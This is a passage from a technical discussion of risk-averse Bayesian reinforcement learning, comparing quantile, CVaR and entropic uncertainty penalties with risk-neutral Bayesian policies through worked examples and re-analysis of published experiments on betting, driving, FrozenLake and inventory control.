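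The 6-state result is consistent with a lower quantile discouraging exploration. The 10-state failure needs a different explanation, because that agent used a 0.5 quantile, which is close to risk-neutral once there is enough data. Its plans also held the posterior fixed, so they ignored the value of information. The experiment doesn't include a risk-neutral Bayesian policy that accounts for future learning, so it can't show how much of the 10-state failure came from the penalty and how much from freezing the posterior.

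A simplified calculation shows why distance makes a nested penalty so much more severe. Suppose the agent must make several moves in a row to reach a reward, and a failed move ends the attempt. For each move it has a separate Beta(4, 1) belief about the chance of success, which has a mean of 0.8 and a 10% quantile of 0.56. The nested score multiplies the quantiles together:

| Moves needed | Chance of success using means | Using 10% quantiles | Ratio |
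| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.0056 | 0.04 |

A penalty that removes 30% of the value of a reward one move away removes 96% of the value of a reward nine moves away. The agent can reduce its uncertainty about later moves only by making the earlier ones, but the penalties on later moves make the earlier ones look unattractive.

In the same paper's other experiment, where exploring could lead to large losses, the more cautious 0.3 quantile generally had lower regret than the 0.5 quantile.

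## When the penalty prevents large losses

A penalty on posterior uncertainty keeps an agent away from unfamiliar actions, some of which would have caused large losses. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a minority. A doctor may prefer a milder treatment that does slightly worse for most patients but avoids the harm.

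Penalising posterior uncertainty makes sense when the posterior gives substantial probability to a model in which the new action is bad, the loss in that model is large or permanent, and the agent has a safe alternative. Even then, the agent has a lower expected reward than it would under the risk-neutral Bayesian policy, in exchange for avoiding the worst cases.

### A gamble with no way back

Song and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can play safe, earning $c$ per period and staying where it is, or take a risky action that permanently commits it. The risky action gives 0 at first, then earns 1 per period in a good environment or loses $L$ per period in a bad one. Here $L=1$, and the other numbers are the same as in the self-confirming trap: $c=0.3$, a discount factor of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 that the environment is good.

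Always taking the safe action is again worth 3. The risky action is worth $0.9/0.1=9$ in the good environment and −9 in the bad one, so its mean value is $0.8\times9-0.2\times9=5.4$. Posterior-mean planning therefore chooses the risky action. The risk-neutral Bayesian policy does too, because the safe action reveals nothing and, after the risky action, there is no later choice that information could improve.

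An agent that uses a lower quantile with $\alpha$ of at most 20% gives the risky action a score of −9 and plays safe. A CVaR agent plays safe if $\alpha$ is below 60%, and an agent that subtracts $k$ standard deviations does so if $k$ is above 1/3. The two choices lead to the following regret:

| Choice | Good environment (80%) | Bad environment (20%) | Expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
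| Risky action | 0 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Safe action | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |

The cautious rule eliminates the 20% chance of a regret of 12, but it introduces an 80% chance of a regret of 6 and lowers expected reward by 2.4.

Song and colleagues use this example to define posterior downside exposure. A policy $\pi$ has $(\beta,\Lambda)$-posterior downside exposure if, under the posterior $b$,

$$\Pr_{P\sim b}\big(V_P^*(s_0)-V_P^\pi(s_0)\ge\Lambda\big)\ge\beta,$$

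where $V_P^*(s_0)$ is the best achievable value from the starting state in environment $P$ and $V_P^\pi(s_0)$ is the value of the policy there. In other words, there is a probability of at least $\beta$ that the policy's regret is $\Lambda$ or more. The risky policy has (0.2, 12) exposure, while the safe policy has no exposure at any threshold above 6.

The choice of threshold matters because a missed gain adds to regret just as a loss does. The probability that regret exceeds 5 is 80% under the safe policy and 20% under the other. Someone who cares more about losing 9 than about missing a gain of 9 needs a measure based on reward instead.

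Changing the numbers shows what each condition contributes. An agent using the 5% quantile plays safe in every row of this table:

| Change to the example | Regret from taking the risk, if bad | Regret from playing safe, if good | Expected reward given up by playing safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 6 | 2.4 |
| The bad environment has a probability of only 5% | 12 | 6 | 5.1 |
| The loss is only 0.2 per period | 4.8 | 6 | 3.8 |
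| The agent can go back to playing safe after one bad period | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

In the last two rows, caution increases the worst possible regret. The agent still refuses because its score doesn't include what it would miss in the good environment.

The safe alternative also has to be good enough. If it lost 1 per period, as it might for a patient whose illness gets worse without treatment, it would be worth −10, and the quantile agent would take the risk, which it values at −9.

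A risk-neutral agent avoids a bad enough gamble even without a penalty. With a 20% chance of the bad environment, it plays safe if the loss is more than 2.33 per period. With a loss of 1 per period, it plays safe if the bad environment is more than one-third likely. The penalty therefore changes the decision only when the gamble is favourable on average.

### The shortcut in FrozenLake

Song and colleagues tested this kind of caution in a version of FrozenLake, a standard problem in which an agent crosses a 4×4 grid of ice. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and then restarts in a random safe cell. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction half the time and to each side a quarter of the time. Four cells are holes. An agent in a hole has a 20% chance of getting out at each step, so it stays there for five steps on average.

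One action in the top row is a shortcut that takes the agent either to a cell two moves from the goal or into a hole. The chance of landing in the hole was 70% in one version of the experiment and 90% in the other. The agent was given the rewards but had to learn where every action leads. Each method had 100 runs of 4,500 steps, with a discount factor of 0.8.

The comparison included agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, an agent whose quantile rises as it learns, and posterior sampling. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one model from its posterior, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then draws again. Some early draws make the shortcut look much safer than it is, so the agent takes it and falls into the hole.

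All the quantile agents had lower regret than posterior sampling in both versions. Among the fixed quantiles, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, and 0.1 sometimes did worse than 0.3. Song and colleagues conclude that some caution helps while the agent has little data about the shortcut, but too much caution also causes large regret.

The agent's prior suggests a more specific explanation. It treats all 16 cells as equally likely results of any action, so every untried action might lead straight to the goal. The belief about that chance is Beta(1, 15), and the quantile determines how attractive it looks:

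| Score | Chance that an untried action leads straight to the goal |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | 6.3% |
| 0.5 quantile | 4.5% |
| 0.3 quantile | 2.3% |
| 0.1 quantile | 0.7% |

An agent using the 0.5 quantile has more reason to try new actions, including the shortcut. An agent using the 0.1 quantile has little reason to try anything new once it has found a route that works, so it may settle for a poor one.

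The same prior assigns the hole at the end of the shortcut a probability of only 1/16, when the true probability is 70% or 90%, so some of the benefit of caution may come from correcting for a bad prior. As in RiverSwim, the experiment had no risk-neutral Bayesian policy for comparison. Posterior sampling explores on purpose, so the best test of the penalty is to compare the 0.3 setting with the nearly risk-neutral 0.5 setting.

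Song and colleagues also tracked the safety of each agent's current policy, measured as the value it would exceed with 90% posterior probability. The agent with the rising quantile generally had the highest value, even though it was less cautious later on. Each value was based on the agent's own posterior, so an agent that had learned more had an advantage. Exploration can therefore raise the lower quantile that a cautious agent tries to protect.

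Using a quantile at every step also gives a weaker guarantee than the quantile's level suggests. Song and colleagues prove that if the agent uses the quantile $\bar\alpha$ in each of $S$ states, then with posterior probability at least $(1-\bar\alpha)^S$, the policy's true value is at least its nested score in every state. For 16 states, this bound is 19% at $\bar\alpha=0.1$ and 0.3% at $\bar\alpha=0.3$. A 90% guarantee would need $\bar\alpha$ to be about 0.0066. The true probability can be much higher than the bound, because the proof requires the estimates for all 16 states to hold at once. Optimising the 10% quantile of the policy's value directly would avoid this problem, but it is NP-hard in general.

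### CVaR as a game against an adversary

Earlier, in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) instead kept the posterior in the state and used the static CVaR of the total reward, which penalises outcome noise as well as posterior uncertainty.

Their method treats CVaR as a game. An adversary changes the probabilities of outcomes to minimise the agent's expected reward, but it can't multiply any probability by more than $1/\alpha$. In the earlier gamble with $\alpha=25\%$, the adversary can multiply the 20% chance of the bad environment by four. The expected reward is then $0.8\times(-9)+0.2\times9=-5.4$, which is also the average over the worst quarter of cases.

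When there are several steps, the adversary has to spread its budget over them. A number $y$, which starts at $\alpha$, tracks what is left. After each action, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state $s'$ by a factor $\xi(s')$ between 0 and $1/y$, while keeping the total probability at 1. If the agent then arrives in $s'$, $y$ becomes $y\,\xi(s')$. With a fair coin and $\alpha=25\%$, the adversary can double the chance of a loss twice, which makes two losses in a row certain and uses up its budget.

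The adversary changes the agent's own predicted probabilities, which combine uncertainty about the model with noise within each model. Rigter and colleagues prove that the adversary in effect divides one budget between making bad models more likely and making bad outcomes more likely within each model. Their planner searches a tree of simulated futures in which the agent and the adversary take turns.

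They tested it in two problems:

- **Betting.** The agent starts with 10 units of money and can stake 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 in each of six rounds at even odds. Its belief about the chance of winning is Beta(10/11, 1/11), which has a mean of 91%. A single loss reduces that mean to 45%.
- **Driving.** A car crosses a network of highways, main roads, streets and lanes. The agent doesn't know the distribution of travel times for any of these road types. It loses reward for time spent and gains 80 on arrival.

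The benchmark was a planner that approximates the risk-neutral Bayesian policy. Rigter and colleagues ran each method 2,000 times and drew a new environment from the agent's prior every time, so a wrong prior can't explain the results.

| Problem | Planner | Worst 3% of runs | Worst 20% of runs | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betting | Risk-neutral | 0.0 | 17.1 | 59.4 |
| Betting | CVaR, $\alpha=20\%$ | 0.0 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
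| Betting | CVaR, $\alpha=3\%$ | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving | Risk-neutral | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Driving | CVaR, $\alpha=20\%$ | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Driving | CVaR, $\alpha=3\%$ | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

In the betting problem, the 3% planner avoids ruin by hardly betting. The first bet loses about 9% of the time, so the worst 3% of runs would begin with a loss. The planner keeps its 10 units but gives up an average gain of 49. The 20% planner improves the worst fifth of runs by 3, about twice the standard error of the difference, but still loses everything in the worst 3%.

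Caution gave a better trade-off in the driving problem. The 20% planner did 11.8 worse on average but 13.4 better in the worst 3% of runs. Going from 20% to 3% lowered average performance by another 8.8 and improved the worst 3% of runs by only another 4.6.

Another result shows why it matters to plan with the full posterior. Rigter and colleagues also optimised the 3% CVaR in the posterior-mean model of the betting game, and that planner ended with 0 in its worst 3% of runs. The model fixes the chance of winning at 91%, so six losses in a row have a probability of one in 1.8 million. Under the agent's actual beliefs the probability is about 1.9%, because each loss raises the probability that the game is a bad one.

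### What later work found about the game

Rigter and colleagues stated that the solution of their game equals the best achievable CVaR. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this is false in general for a family of methods that includes Rigter and colleagues' method. The equality can fail because CVaR requires the agent to commit to a policy before the adversary responds, but in the game the agent can see how much of the budget is left and adapt to it.

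A small example shows the error. An agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room, it chooses between a certain loss of 10 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 20 or winning 10. The second room pays 0. At $\alpha=50\%$, CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes. With the certain loss, that average is −10. With the gamble, the worst half is split equally between losing 20 and getting 0, so the average is also −10. The best achievable CVaR is therefore −10, and choosing randomly between the two options doesn't improve it.

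In the game, the adversary first decides how likely the agent is to enter the first room:

| Chance of the first room | Value of the gamble with the remaining budget | Agent's choice | Value of the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −20 | Certain loss | −5 |
| 75% | −10 | Either | −7.5 |
| 100% | −5 | Gamble | −5 |

The adversary's best choice is 75%, so the game has a value of −7.5, which no real policy can achieve. The agent would enter one of the rooms rather than accept a certain loss of 8, although −8 is better than −10.

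Hau and colleagues show that dividing the budget into finer steps doesn't remove the error. Methods that add the reward collected so far to the state, such as Bäuerle and Ott's, avoid this error. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failures to a gap between the value the method calculates for a policy and its true CVaR. They also find a decision problem in which no single policy of this type is optimal at every starting $\alpha$, and they recommend training a separate policy for the $\alpha$ of interest.

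The results in the table are still valid, because Rigter and colleagues measured them from simulated rewards. But their evidence that the planner was close to optimal at betting is weaker, because the main benchmark used the same flawed method. Rigter's later thesis applies risk-averse optimisation to learning from a fixed dataset.

### Protection when uncertainty keeps returning

In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) penalised only posterior uncertainty by applying the entropic score to a policy's expected total reward in each possible environment.

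In a grid where falling into water ended the episode and reduced the reward by 10, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, differing only slightly in the number of falls. Risk-seeking agents had higher regret. The agent can start again after a fall and keeps what it has learned, so the uncertainty penalty has little time to make a difference.

In the second test, the agent had to decide when to take an option whose value varied randomly. The CVaR agent and the entropic agent with $\lambda=0.001$ were overly cautious, while the entropic agents with $\lambda=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$ behaved much like a risk-neutral agent. The formula predicts the opposite, since a larger $\lambda$ means a larger penalty. Training noise may explain the difference better than the penalty does.

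The published version of the paper, *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2020), has different experiments, which compare a fixed task with a series of changing ones. In one, the agent moved along a chain of states towards a large reward and could fall back to the start. Every method found the same behaviour when the task stayed the same, but only the method that penalised posterior uncertainty found a good risk-averse policy when each episode began in an environment that the agent couldn't identify.

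The driving and betting tests of Rigter and colleagues also began every run with a new environment. In such cases the agent is always near the start of learning, so a penalty can prevent more losses. In a single long task, the penalty affects only the early losses, so its value depends on how large those can be.

### The irreversibility effect

A risk-neutral agent may also hold back if it expects to learn more before it has to commit. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described it in 1974. Their concerns included the development of natural areas. If a valley may turn out to be worth preserving, building on it now destroys the option to decide later with better information, and even a risk-neutral planner should count that loss against building.

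The earlier gamble can show this effect with one change. Suppose that after the first period the agent finds out, whatever it has done, whether the environment is good or bad. It can then play safe once and take the risky action only if the news is good. This plan is worth

$$0.3+0.9\,(0.8\times9+0.2\times3)=7.32,$$

compared with 5.4 for taking the risk at once.

| Rule | First action | Expected reward | Largest regret |
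| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior-mean planning | Risky | 5.4 | 12 |
| Risk-neutral Bayesian policy | Safe | 7.32 | 0.6 |
| 20% quantile, posterior frozen during planning | Safe | 7.32 | 0.6 |

The risk-neutral Bayesian policy gets all of the protection without a penalty. The quantile agent behaves the same way, but because the risky action has a low score. When the news arrives, the agent's uncertainty disappears and so does the penalty. The penalty raises expected reward by 1.92 compared with posterior-mean planning, but it adds nothing for an agent that already plans for the news. A comparison with an agent that ignores future learning can therefore overstate how useful a penalty is.

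The effect depends on the commitment being permanent. If the agent could return to playing safe after one bad period, taking the risk immediately would be worth 7.51, slightly more than waiting. The effect also depends on the agent receiving news while it plays safe, which never happens in the self-confirming trap.

Expecting to learn doesn't always favour caution, either. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed this in 2000 with a model of pollution that builds up over time. Better information later makes it easier to adapt, which can justify polluting more now. With constant relative risk aversion, the prospect of learning reduces early pollution if risk aversion is below 1 and increases it if above 1. A value of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, which was also the threshold for Brennan's investor.

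The effect of a penalty depends on when the news arrives. If the news about the gamble arrives after $n$ periods, waiting for it is worth $3+4.8\times0.9^n$. For up to six periods, this is more than the 5.4 from gambling at once, so even the risk-neutral agent waits. If the news takes seven periods, waiting is worth 5.30 and the risk-neutral agent gambles at once, with a 20% chance of a regret of 12. A penalised agent that waits gives up only 0.10 in expected reward, and its largest possible regret is 3.1. If the news never comes, the same caution lowers expected reward by 2.4.

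## What the penalty costs in expected reward

If the agent's prior is correct, no penalty can raise its expected reward above that of the risk-neutral Bayesian policy. A correct prior here means that the true environment $\theta$ is a random draw from that prior. Write $V_\theta^\pi$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$. By definition, the risk-neutral Bayesian policy $\pi_B$ maximises the average of $V_\theta^\pi$ over the prior, among all rules for choosing actions from what the agent has seen so far. A penalised agent also chooses its actions from what it has seen, so its policy $\pi_{\text{pen}}$ is one of the candidates:

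$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V_\theta^{\pi_{\text{pen}}}\big]\le\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V_\theta^{\pi}\big]=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V_\theta^{\pi_B}\big].$$

This holds for every penalty formula, nested or static, whether or not the agent's plan allows for future learning. It also holds after any set of observations, if the posterior replaces the prior.

The inequality holds on average, so a penalised agent can still earn more than an unpenalised one in particular environments, as it did in the bad version of the irreversible gamble. How much expected reward it loses depends mainly on whether it is choosing how much of something to do or choosing between separate actions.

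### Adjustable actions

In Brainard's problem, the expected loss is quadratic in the action $a$ and its slope is zero at the best action $a^*$. An agent that chooses $a$ instead therefore has an extra expected loss of

$$(b^2+s^2)(a-a^*)^2.$$

With the earlier numbers ($b=1$, $s=0.5$ and a target of 10), a penalty of $\lambda=1$ moves the action from 8 to 6.67. This raises the expected loss by $1.25\times1.33^2=2.22$ from its minimum of 20, which excludes the noise variance because no action can change it.

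| Penalty $\lambda$ | Action | Extra expected loss | Posterior variance of the mean outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.00 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.84 | 0.03 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.27 | 0.66 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 11.25 | 6.3 |

For small penalties, the variance falls roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, while the extra loss grows with its square. A small penalty therefore reduces the variance with very little extra loss. But raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 adds 9.0 to the loss and removes only 4.9 from the variance.

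Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, proved a similar result for single decisions with concave rewards. Their agent optimises against a worst case near the observed data, and a parameter $\delta$ sets how far from the data it can be. For small $\delta$, this is almost the same as subtracting a multiple of the reward's variance, so it penalises outcome noise too. They found that a little robustness reduces the variance of the reward on new data by almost an order of magnitude more than it changes the mean. In a portfolio of ten assets chosen from 50 months of returns, $\delta=3$ reduced the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. The usual confidence levels, such as 90% or 95%, gave much more conservative portfolios.

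The driving test of Rigter and colleagues shows the same diminishing returns in a sequential problem. They drew each environment from the agent's prior, so the basic limit applies, although all their planners were approximate. Two of the planners aimed to improve the worst 20% of runs:

| Planner | Mean | Worst 20% of runs | Worst 3% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
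| CVaR, policy gradient | 49.7 | 24.7 | 10.1 |
| CVaR, tree search | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |

The policy-gradient planner, which improves a policy in small steps, raised the average of the worst 20% by 3.2. Its mean was 0.5 lower, about one standard error. The tree-search planner raised that average by another 3.1 but lowered the mean by a further 11.3.

The figure of 2.22 for Brainard's problem covers only the first period. In the earlier five-period example, the smaller action also left the agent with a posterior variance of 0.173 instead of 0.152 at the start of the second period. The lowest loss it can then achieve is 14.8 instead of 13.2, even if it drops the penalty. This increase in later loss is roughly proportional to the reduction in the action, because 8 is the best action only for the current period. For an agent that plans further ahead, small deviations from the risk-neutral Bayesian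 action add little loss, but that action may be larger than 8 because a larger action helps the agent learn.

### Separate actions

When the actions are discrete, a penalty doesn't reduce expected reward until it changes which action is chosen. The loss is then the full difference in expected reward between the two actions. In the running example with one period left, subtracting $k$ standard deviations causes no loss up to $k=0.2$ and a loss of 0.2 for any larger $k$.

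In a single decision, an agent rejects a new action for a safe one only if the new action's advantage in expected reward is smaller than its penalty $ks$, so it gives up at most $ks$.

Over many different decisions, the average cost of a small penalty is again second order. Suppose an agent meets new actions whose posterior means are spread evenly between −1 and 1, each with $s=1$. The penalty makes it reject the ones with means between 0 and $k$, so its average cost per decision is

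$$\int_0^k \frac m2\,dm=\frac{k^2}{4},$$

which is 0.0025 for $k=0.1$.

Repeated decisions change this, because the agent also loses what it would have learned. Over ten periods, trying the new action in the running example is worth 4.76. An agent that plans with a frozen posterior loses all of this if $k$ is raised from 0.19 to 0.21. If each of the evenly spread actions is available for ten periods instead of one, and one trial reveals its value, the average loss from $k=0.1$ relative to the same planner without a penalty rises 77-fold, from 0.0025 to about 0.19.

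### When the prior is wrong

A penalised agent can earn more on average than a risk-neutral one if their prior makes unfamiliar actions look better than they are. In the irreversible gamble, both agents believe that 80% of environments are good. If only half are, the risky action (worth 9 or −9) is worth 0 on average, while playing safe is worth 3. The risk-neutral agent still takes the risk, so the penalised agent, which plays safe, earns 3 more on average.

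The penalty raises expected reward whenever fewer than two-thirds of environments are good. But the prior could also understate the share of good environments. If 95% are good, playing safe lowers expected reward by 5.1, rather than the 2.4 the agent would expect.

A prior that is too wide often makes poorly tested actions look too good. Suppose the mean rewards of different actions follow $N(0,1)$ and each trial adds noise of variance 1, but the agent uses a flat prior, so its posterior means equal the sample averages. One action returned 1.5 in its only trial, and another averaged 1.0 over nine. The agent prefers the first, although the correct posterior means are 0.75 and 0.90. The agent's posterior standard deviations are 1 and 1/3, so a penalty with $k$ above 0.75 makes it switch to the second. An agent with the correct prior would have chosen that action without a penalty.

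In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) bounded how much a wrong prior can change the expected reward of posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's prior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, using the wrong prior for $H$ steps changes expected total reward by at most $2H^2\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=1\%$ and five steps, this is 0.5 out of a possible 5. At 50 steps the bound is 50, the maximum possible reward, so it is no longer informative. They also proved that in the worst case no bound can improve on this one by more than a constant factor.

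For the exact risk-neutral Bayesian policy, a simple argument gives a much tighter bound. Let $P$ be the true distribution of environments and $Q$ the agent's prior. Write $V_P(\pi)$ for the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under $P$, and $\pi_P$ and $\pi_Q$ for the best policies under each distribution. Since $V_Q(\pi_P)\le V_Q(\pi_Q)$,

$$V_P(\pi_P)-V_P(\pi_Q)\le\big[V_P(\pi_P)-V_Q(\pi_P)\big]+\big[V_Q(\pi_Q)-V_P(\pi_Q)\big]\le2\varepsilon H.$$

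The last step holds because each bracket compares one fixed policy under two distributions, and that policy's total reward is always between 0 and $H$. For $\varepsilon=1\%$ and 50 steps, the agent loses at most 1 of a possible 50 in expected reward by using the wrong prior. A penalised agent can't earn more than $V_P(\pi_P)$, so it can't beat the risk-neutral agent by more than 1. A large gain over the exact policy therefore requires a badly wrong prior, as in the gamble, where the agent's probability was wrong by 30 percentage points.

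### When the comparison is with an approximation

The exact risk-neutral policy takes a lot of computation, so many experiments compare a penalised agent with a simpler policy instead. The penalised agent can then earn more reward than that simpler policy, even when the prior is correct.

Posterior sampling keeps exploring even when there is no time left to use what it learns. Suppose one period remains and the new action has $\mu\sim N(-0.2,1)$. The agent draws a positive value 42% of the time and then takes the new action, so its expected reward is −0.084. A penalised agent takes the safe action and earns 0, as does the risk-neutral Bayesian. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a risk-averse version of posterior sampling was more robust than the standard one, particularly with little data, but posterior sampling isn't the best possible risk-neutral benchmark.

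The betting test that Lin and colleagues used for their Bayesian risk model has a similar problem. The gambler can stake up to 5 in each of six rounds, with the same payoffs as in the two-round example. One gambler used CVaR over the worst 60% of the posterior. The other took the maximum-likelihood estimate from the past data and planned as if it were exact. The table shows average profits over 100 data sets:

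| Past results | CVaR, 45% chance of winning | Estimate only, 45% | CVaR, 55% | Estimate only, 55% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7.83 | 5.88 | 16.27 | 15.85 |
| 10 | 8.82 | 6.30 | 17.83 | 17.95 |
| 100 | 9.26 | 9.45 | 18.12 | 18.25 |

With ten past results and a 45% chance of winning, the cautious CVaR gambler earned 40% more. In 40 of the 100 data sets, the estimated chance of winning was below one-third, the break-even point, so the gambler who relied on that estimate never bet. As Lin and colleagues explain, the CVaR gambler also did not bet at first, but started later, after updating its beliefs as results came in. Its advantage in those data sets came from updating, and a risk-neutral gambler who updated in the same way would have started betting sooner.

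The 40 data sets also had three or fewer wins in ten more often than expected. With a 45% chance of winning, this should happen about 27% of the time. At that rate, the gambler who relied on the estimate would average 7.7 instead of 6.3.

### When the test uses one true environment

The basic limit does not apply to a test with a single true environment. If the tester has chosen favourable odds, a bettor who ignores the data and always stakes the maximum will beat every Bayesian. If the odds are unfavourable, someone who never bets will do best.

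Ma and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a 60% chance of winning. The bettor starts with 80 units and stakes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of them in each of eight rounds. A win pays the stake minus a 5% commission, and a loss costs the stake. The bettor starts with a uniform prior, updates it on $N$ past results and then sees every new result whatever the stake, so the bettor doesn't need to explore.

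They repeated the test with 100 independent data sets for each $N$. The table gives the mean profit, with its variance in brackets:

| $N$ | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Risk-neutral Bayes | Quantile over models | CVaR over models | CVaR over models and outcomes | Worst case over models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10.85 (60.53) | 12.33 (16.79) | 12.12 (14.52) | 11.43 (13.04) | 9.09 (12.39) | 0 (0) |
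| 10 | 12.55 (47.63) | 13.31 (14.24) | 14.86 (11.02) | 13.66 (10.08) | 11.63 (9.74) | 0 (0) |
| 50 | 12.78 (14.52) | 15.37 (2.89) | 15.44 (2.05) | 15.26 (1.21) | 14.79 (1.18) | 0 (0) |
| 150 | 15.37 (0.96) | 15.60 (0.82) | 15.55 (0.64) | 15.89 (0.63) | 15.39 (0.67) | 0 (0) |

The worst-case bettor never bets. Ma and colleagues conclude that their Bayesian rules are more robust than rules based on a point estimate, but most of that improvement comes from updating. At $N=5$, updating without any penalty reduces the variance from 60.5 to 16.8, and using CVaR over models reduces it only a little further, to 13.0.

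The variances in the table show how much the bettor's expected profit depends on which data set they happened to see. They don't measure the bettor's risk. Eight bets of 10 at known odds have a variance of about 730.

The differences between the risk-neutral and penalised rules are mostly small compared with their standard errors:

| $N$ | CVaR over models minus risk-neutral | Standard error | Quantile minus risk-neutral | Standard error |
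| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.55 | −0.21 | 0.56 |
| 10 | +0.35 | 0.49 | +1.55 | 0.50 |
| 50 | −0.11 | 0.20 | +0.07 | 0.22 |
| 150 | +0.29 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.12 |

These standard errors treat the averages as independent. All the rules used the same data sets, so the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.

The quantile bettor's rule is slightly optimistic, so its higher profit at $N=10$ is not a benefit of caution. Ma and colleagues define the quantile in terms of costs, and their setting of 0.6 corresponds to the 60% quantile of reward, which is above the median. Optimism raises profit when the true odds are good, but this much optimism would hardly change the bets. When Ma and colleagues solved the same quantile rule with the earlier algorithm of Lin and colleagues, it earned 13.40, almost the same as the risk-neutral 13.31, so the choice of algorithm mattered about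 as much as the choice of rule.

Some of the reported profits are impossible under the stated rules. A bet of 10 earns $0.6\times9.5-0.4\times10=1.7$ on average, so the most any bettor can expect from eight bets is 13.6. Without the commission the maximum is 16, which fits the reported figures, so the results probably leave the commission out.

### An exact version of the betting test

Without the commission, it's possible to solve the game exactly. The risk-neutral bettor stakes 10 whenever the posterior mean chance of winning is at least 50%. The CVaR bettor stakes 10 whenever the average over the worst 60% of the posterior is at least 50%. Both otherwise stake nothing. For $N=5$, their expected profits are:

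| True chance of winning | Risk-neutral Bayes | CVaR over models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 12.40 | 7.46 |
| 40% | −5.37 | −1.69 |
| Average over the uniform prior | 17.89 | 17.10 |

At 60%, the risk-neutral figure matches the 12.33 that Ma and colleagues report, but the CVaR figure is far below their 11.43. After three wins in five, for example, the posterior mean is 57%, so the risk-neutral bettor bets. The average over the worst 60% of the posterior is only 46%, so the CVaR bettor does not bet. The variance across data sets is also higher for the CVaR bettor (27.5 compared with 18.6) because whether it bets depends more on the early results. The reported CVaR figures probably come from a milder rule than the stated one, or from numerical error.

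The column for CVaR over both models and outcomes has a similar problem. Its inner measure averages over the worst 80% of outcomes, so even a bettor who knew the chance of winning was 60% would score each bet at zero before commission and below zero after it. Yet a profit of 15.39 at $N=150$ would require betting almost every time.

The exact cost of the CVaR penalty is 4.9 in expected profit if the true chance is 60%, but the penalty raises expected profit by 3.7 if the true chance is 40%. Averaged over the prior, it costs 0.79, or about 4% of the risk-neutral profit. Testing only at 60% therefore greatly overstates the average cost, and testing only at 40% makes the penalty look like an improvement.

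### Inventory control

Stock levels are adjustable, so moderate caution should add little to the cost. In the inventory problem of Ma and colleagues, each unit costs 2 to order and 4 to hold, and each unit of unmet demand costs 6. The discount factor is 0.8. A manager who knows the demand distribution should top up the stock to the 56% quantile of demand, because $(6-0.2\times2)/(6+4)=0.56$. For Poisson demand with a mean of 10, this is 10 units. Stocking 11 adds only 0.23 to the cost per period, but stocking 12 adds 1.6 and stocking 13 adds 3.9.

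Lin and colleagues tested a six-period version with an average demand of 12 and ten past observations. These are the costs over 100 data sets:

| Rule | Mean cost | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVaR over models, with updating | 81.63 | 5.15 |
| Nested worst case, with updating | 83.25 | 3.46 |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 84.44 | 54.17 |
| Worst case without updating | 99.77 | 0 |

The CVaR manager's costs were 2.8 lower than those of the manager who relied on the estimate, with a standard error of about 0.8. But the comparison again included no risk-neutral manager who updated. Updating seems to matter a lot here, since the worst-case rule with updating cost 16.5 less than the one without.

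Ma and colleagues did include a risk-neutral Bayesian in their inventory test, and compared the rules at several true levels of demand. All the Bayesian rules that updated did better than rules based on a point estimate. The risk-averse versions had lower costs than the risk-neutral one in environments that Ma and colleagues call more adversarial, such as those with average demand below 10. One of these versions uses the same slightly optimistic quantile as in the betting test. It gives more weight to models with low costs, which tend to be those with low demand, and this may partly explain its advantage there. If the prior is correct and the solutions are accurate, the risk-averse versions must lose at least as much at other levels of demand as they gain at these, weighted by prior probability.

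## How the penalty fades as data arrive

An agent that always uses the 10% quantile of its posterior becomes less cautious as it learns, because the posterior narrows while the rule stays the same. In a Markov decision process, the agent subtracts a penalty at every step, so the total depends on how these penalties add up. The large-sample theorems about this cover only actions that the agent keeps taking.

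### The large-sample result

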